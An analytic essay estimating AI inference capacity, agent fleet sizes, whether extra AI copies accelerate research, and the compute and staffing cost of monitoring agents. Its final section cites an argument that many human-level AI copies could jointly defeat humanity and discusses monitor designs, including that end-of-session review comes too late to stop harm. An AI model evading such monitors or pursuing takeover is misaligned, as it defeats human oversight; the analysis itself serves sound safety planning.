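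These totals probably include input as well as output. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, the world's AI services generate about 570 million output tokens per second. Epoch AI calculates that the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion per second at that ratio, using Kimi K2.6. Current use would therefore take up about 3% of these Blackwell chips' capacity. Epoch AI based its calculation on a performance model fitted to 111 benchmark runs, which showed chips reaching about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth.

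Yet some companies were short of compute. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. GPU rental prices rose, and Anthropic paid a premium for SpaceX's chips. The shortage arose partly because compute was unevenly distributed, as SpaceX had capacity to spare for its competitors. It also arose because many chips were being used to train models or select advertisements, and because the leading companies' models probably take more compute to run than Kimi K2.6.

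The number of agents a fleet can run also depends on how they are used. Long coding sessions now dominate the traffic of AI services, according to Quilici and colleagues, and with 128,000 tokens of input the same Blackwell chips could generate only 500 million tokens per second. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, or a little over half the output of one agent running nonstop at 20 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used that much, they would need around 200 million tokens per second. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, and demand at that level could reach 4 billion tokens per second, eight times what the chips could supply for long sessions.

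Token counts exaggerate how much agents produce. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. If the agents had 320 input tokens for each output token, as in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions, they would have written only about 23 billion of the 7.3 trillion.

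Epoch AI expected a shortage because demand was growing about 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Google's figures support a smaller gap. The company's volume rose 3.3-fold in the ten months to May 2026, or about fourfold a year. Li later found that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year.

By October, Li and Bye were also considering the possibility of excess capacity. If a fifth of the hardware made through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. To sell all that capacity for $1 trillion, companies would have to cut prices by 60–80%. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling 47% a quarter, so cuts of that size could come within two or three quarters. The chips might then run very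 cheap agents rather than sit idle, but many companies that borrowed to buy them would still lose money.

### Whether more copies speed up research

The effects would be largest if a company used its agents to improve AI itself. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers have around 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers, so even a million capable agents would greatly expand that workforce. Agents cannot yet fully replace employees, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

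Even agents as good as human researchers would need chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection with a formula economists use for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With today's researchers, compute and pace of progress all set to 1, and the two inputs weighted equally, it is:

pace = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

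The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. Below zero, extra researchers help less and less if compute stays fixed. At ρ = −0.2, the value in Forethought's example, the formula gives:

| Researchers, compared with today | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | 2.8 times | 6 times | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |

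Forethought puts the limit on the speed-up at about 30 times, so even under this version of the objection, a decade of progress could fit into four months. But the limit is very sensitive to ρ. It falls to 4 times when ρ is −0.5, rises to about 1,000 times when ρ is −0.1, and disappears when ρ is zero or above. No one has observed research with a million times as many researchers, so the value of ρ at that scale is a guess.

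Compute for experiments could become scarce under Dean's forecast. In late 2027, the leading company uses 35% of 15 million H100e for experiments, or about 9 H100e for each of its 600,000 AI copies. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers had about 6.1 million H100e. If half of that was for research, they had roughly 300 H100e of research compute per employee. Each copy would also think about 30 times as fast as a person, so it would have about 1,000 times less experiment compute per thought than those employees had.

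Agents with a fixed number of chips could choose experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. They could also make training more efficient, so that the same chips could run more experiments. The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. If methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, adding agents won't remove the need for large tests.

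Even with plenty of chips, running more AI researchers might not lead to more discoveries. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds no discoveries if it repeats the first team's work. More researchers help only if someone can divide the problem, coordinate the parts and combine the results. Copies of a single model may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they tend to produce the same ideas, but they can also share what they learn more easily than people can.

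If dividing the work is the main difficulty, a company would do better with fewer, faster copies. In Dean's model of the hypothetical inference chip, the company can make each copy 30 times as fast by cutting total output to one-fifteenth. The benefit of doing so depends on how much of the research has to happen in sequence, so the number of agents alone is a poor predictor of the pace of progress.

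### The cost of monitoring

Karnofsky counted AI copies to argue that enough human-level AIs could together defeat humanity, even if none was smarter than a person. One safeguard is to have another model read what the agents do and report anything suspicious. A model needs less compute to read text than to write it, and we can roughly estimate how much this monitoring would need from Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6.

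At peak arithmetic speed, the rack reads an 8,000-token input in 1 millisecond. When it handles about 870 requests at once, reading that input and writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1.5 milliseconds of rack time per request. A monitor of the same size as the model needs 0.125 milliseconds to read only the answer, which adds 8% to the rack time. Reading both the input and the answer takes 1.125 milliseconds and adds 75%. A monitor that needs a tenth of the compute would add 0.8% or 7.5%. If that monitor read both the input and the answer for half of all requests, it would add just under 4%, similar to the 4% of chips assigned to monitoring in Dean's forecast.

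For long agent sessions, the compute needed for monitoring depends on how often the monitor reads the session. If it reread the whole session after every step, it would process 142,000 tokens each time to check a few thousand new ones, and would use more than ten times as much compute as the agent. It could avoid this rereading by keeping its own cache of the session, but the cache would take up memory that could have served other agents. Reading each session once at the end would take much less compute, but would be too late to stop a harmful action.

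People would have to check the monitor's alarms, and better chips don't lower the cost of their time. Suppose a monitor raises one alarm per 10,000 hours of an agent's work and a person needs 15 minutes to check it. Three million agents running nonstop would then require about 315 people working 40 hours a week, and 25 million agents would require about 2,600, roughly a quarter as many people as the leading developers employ.
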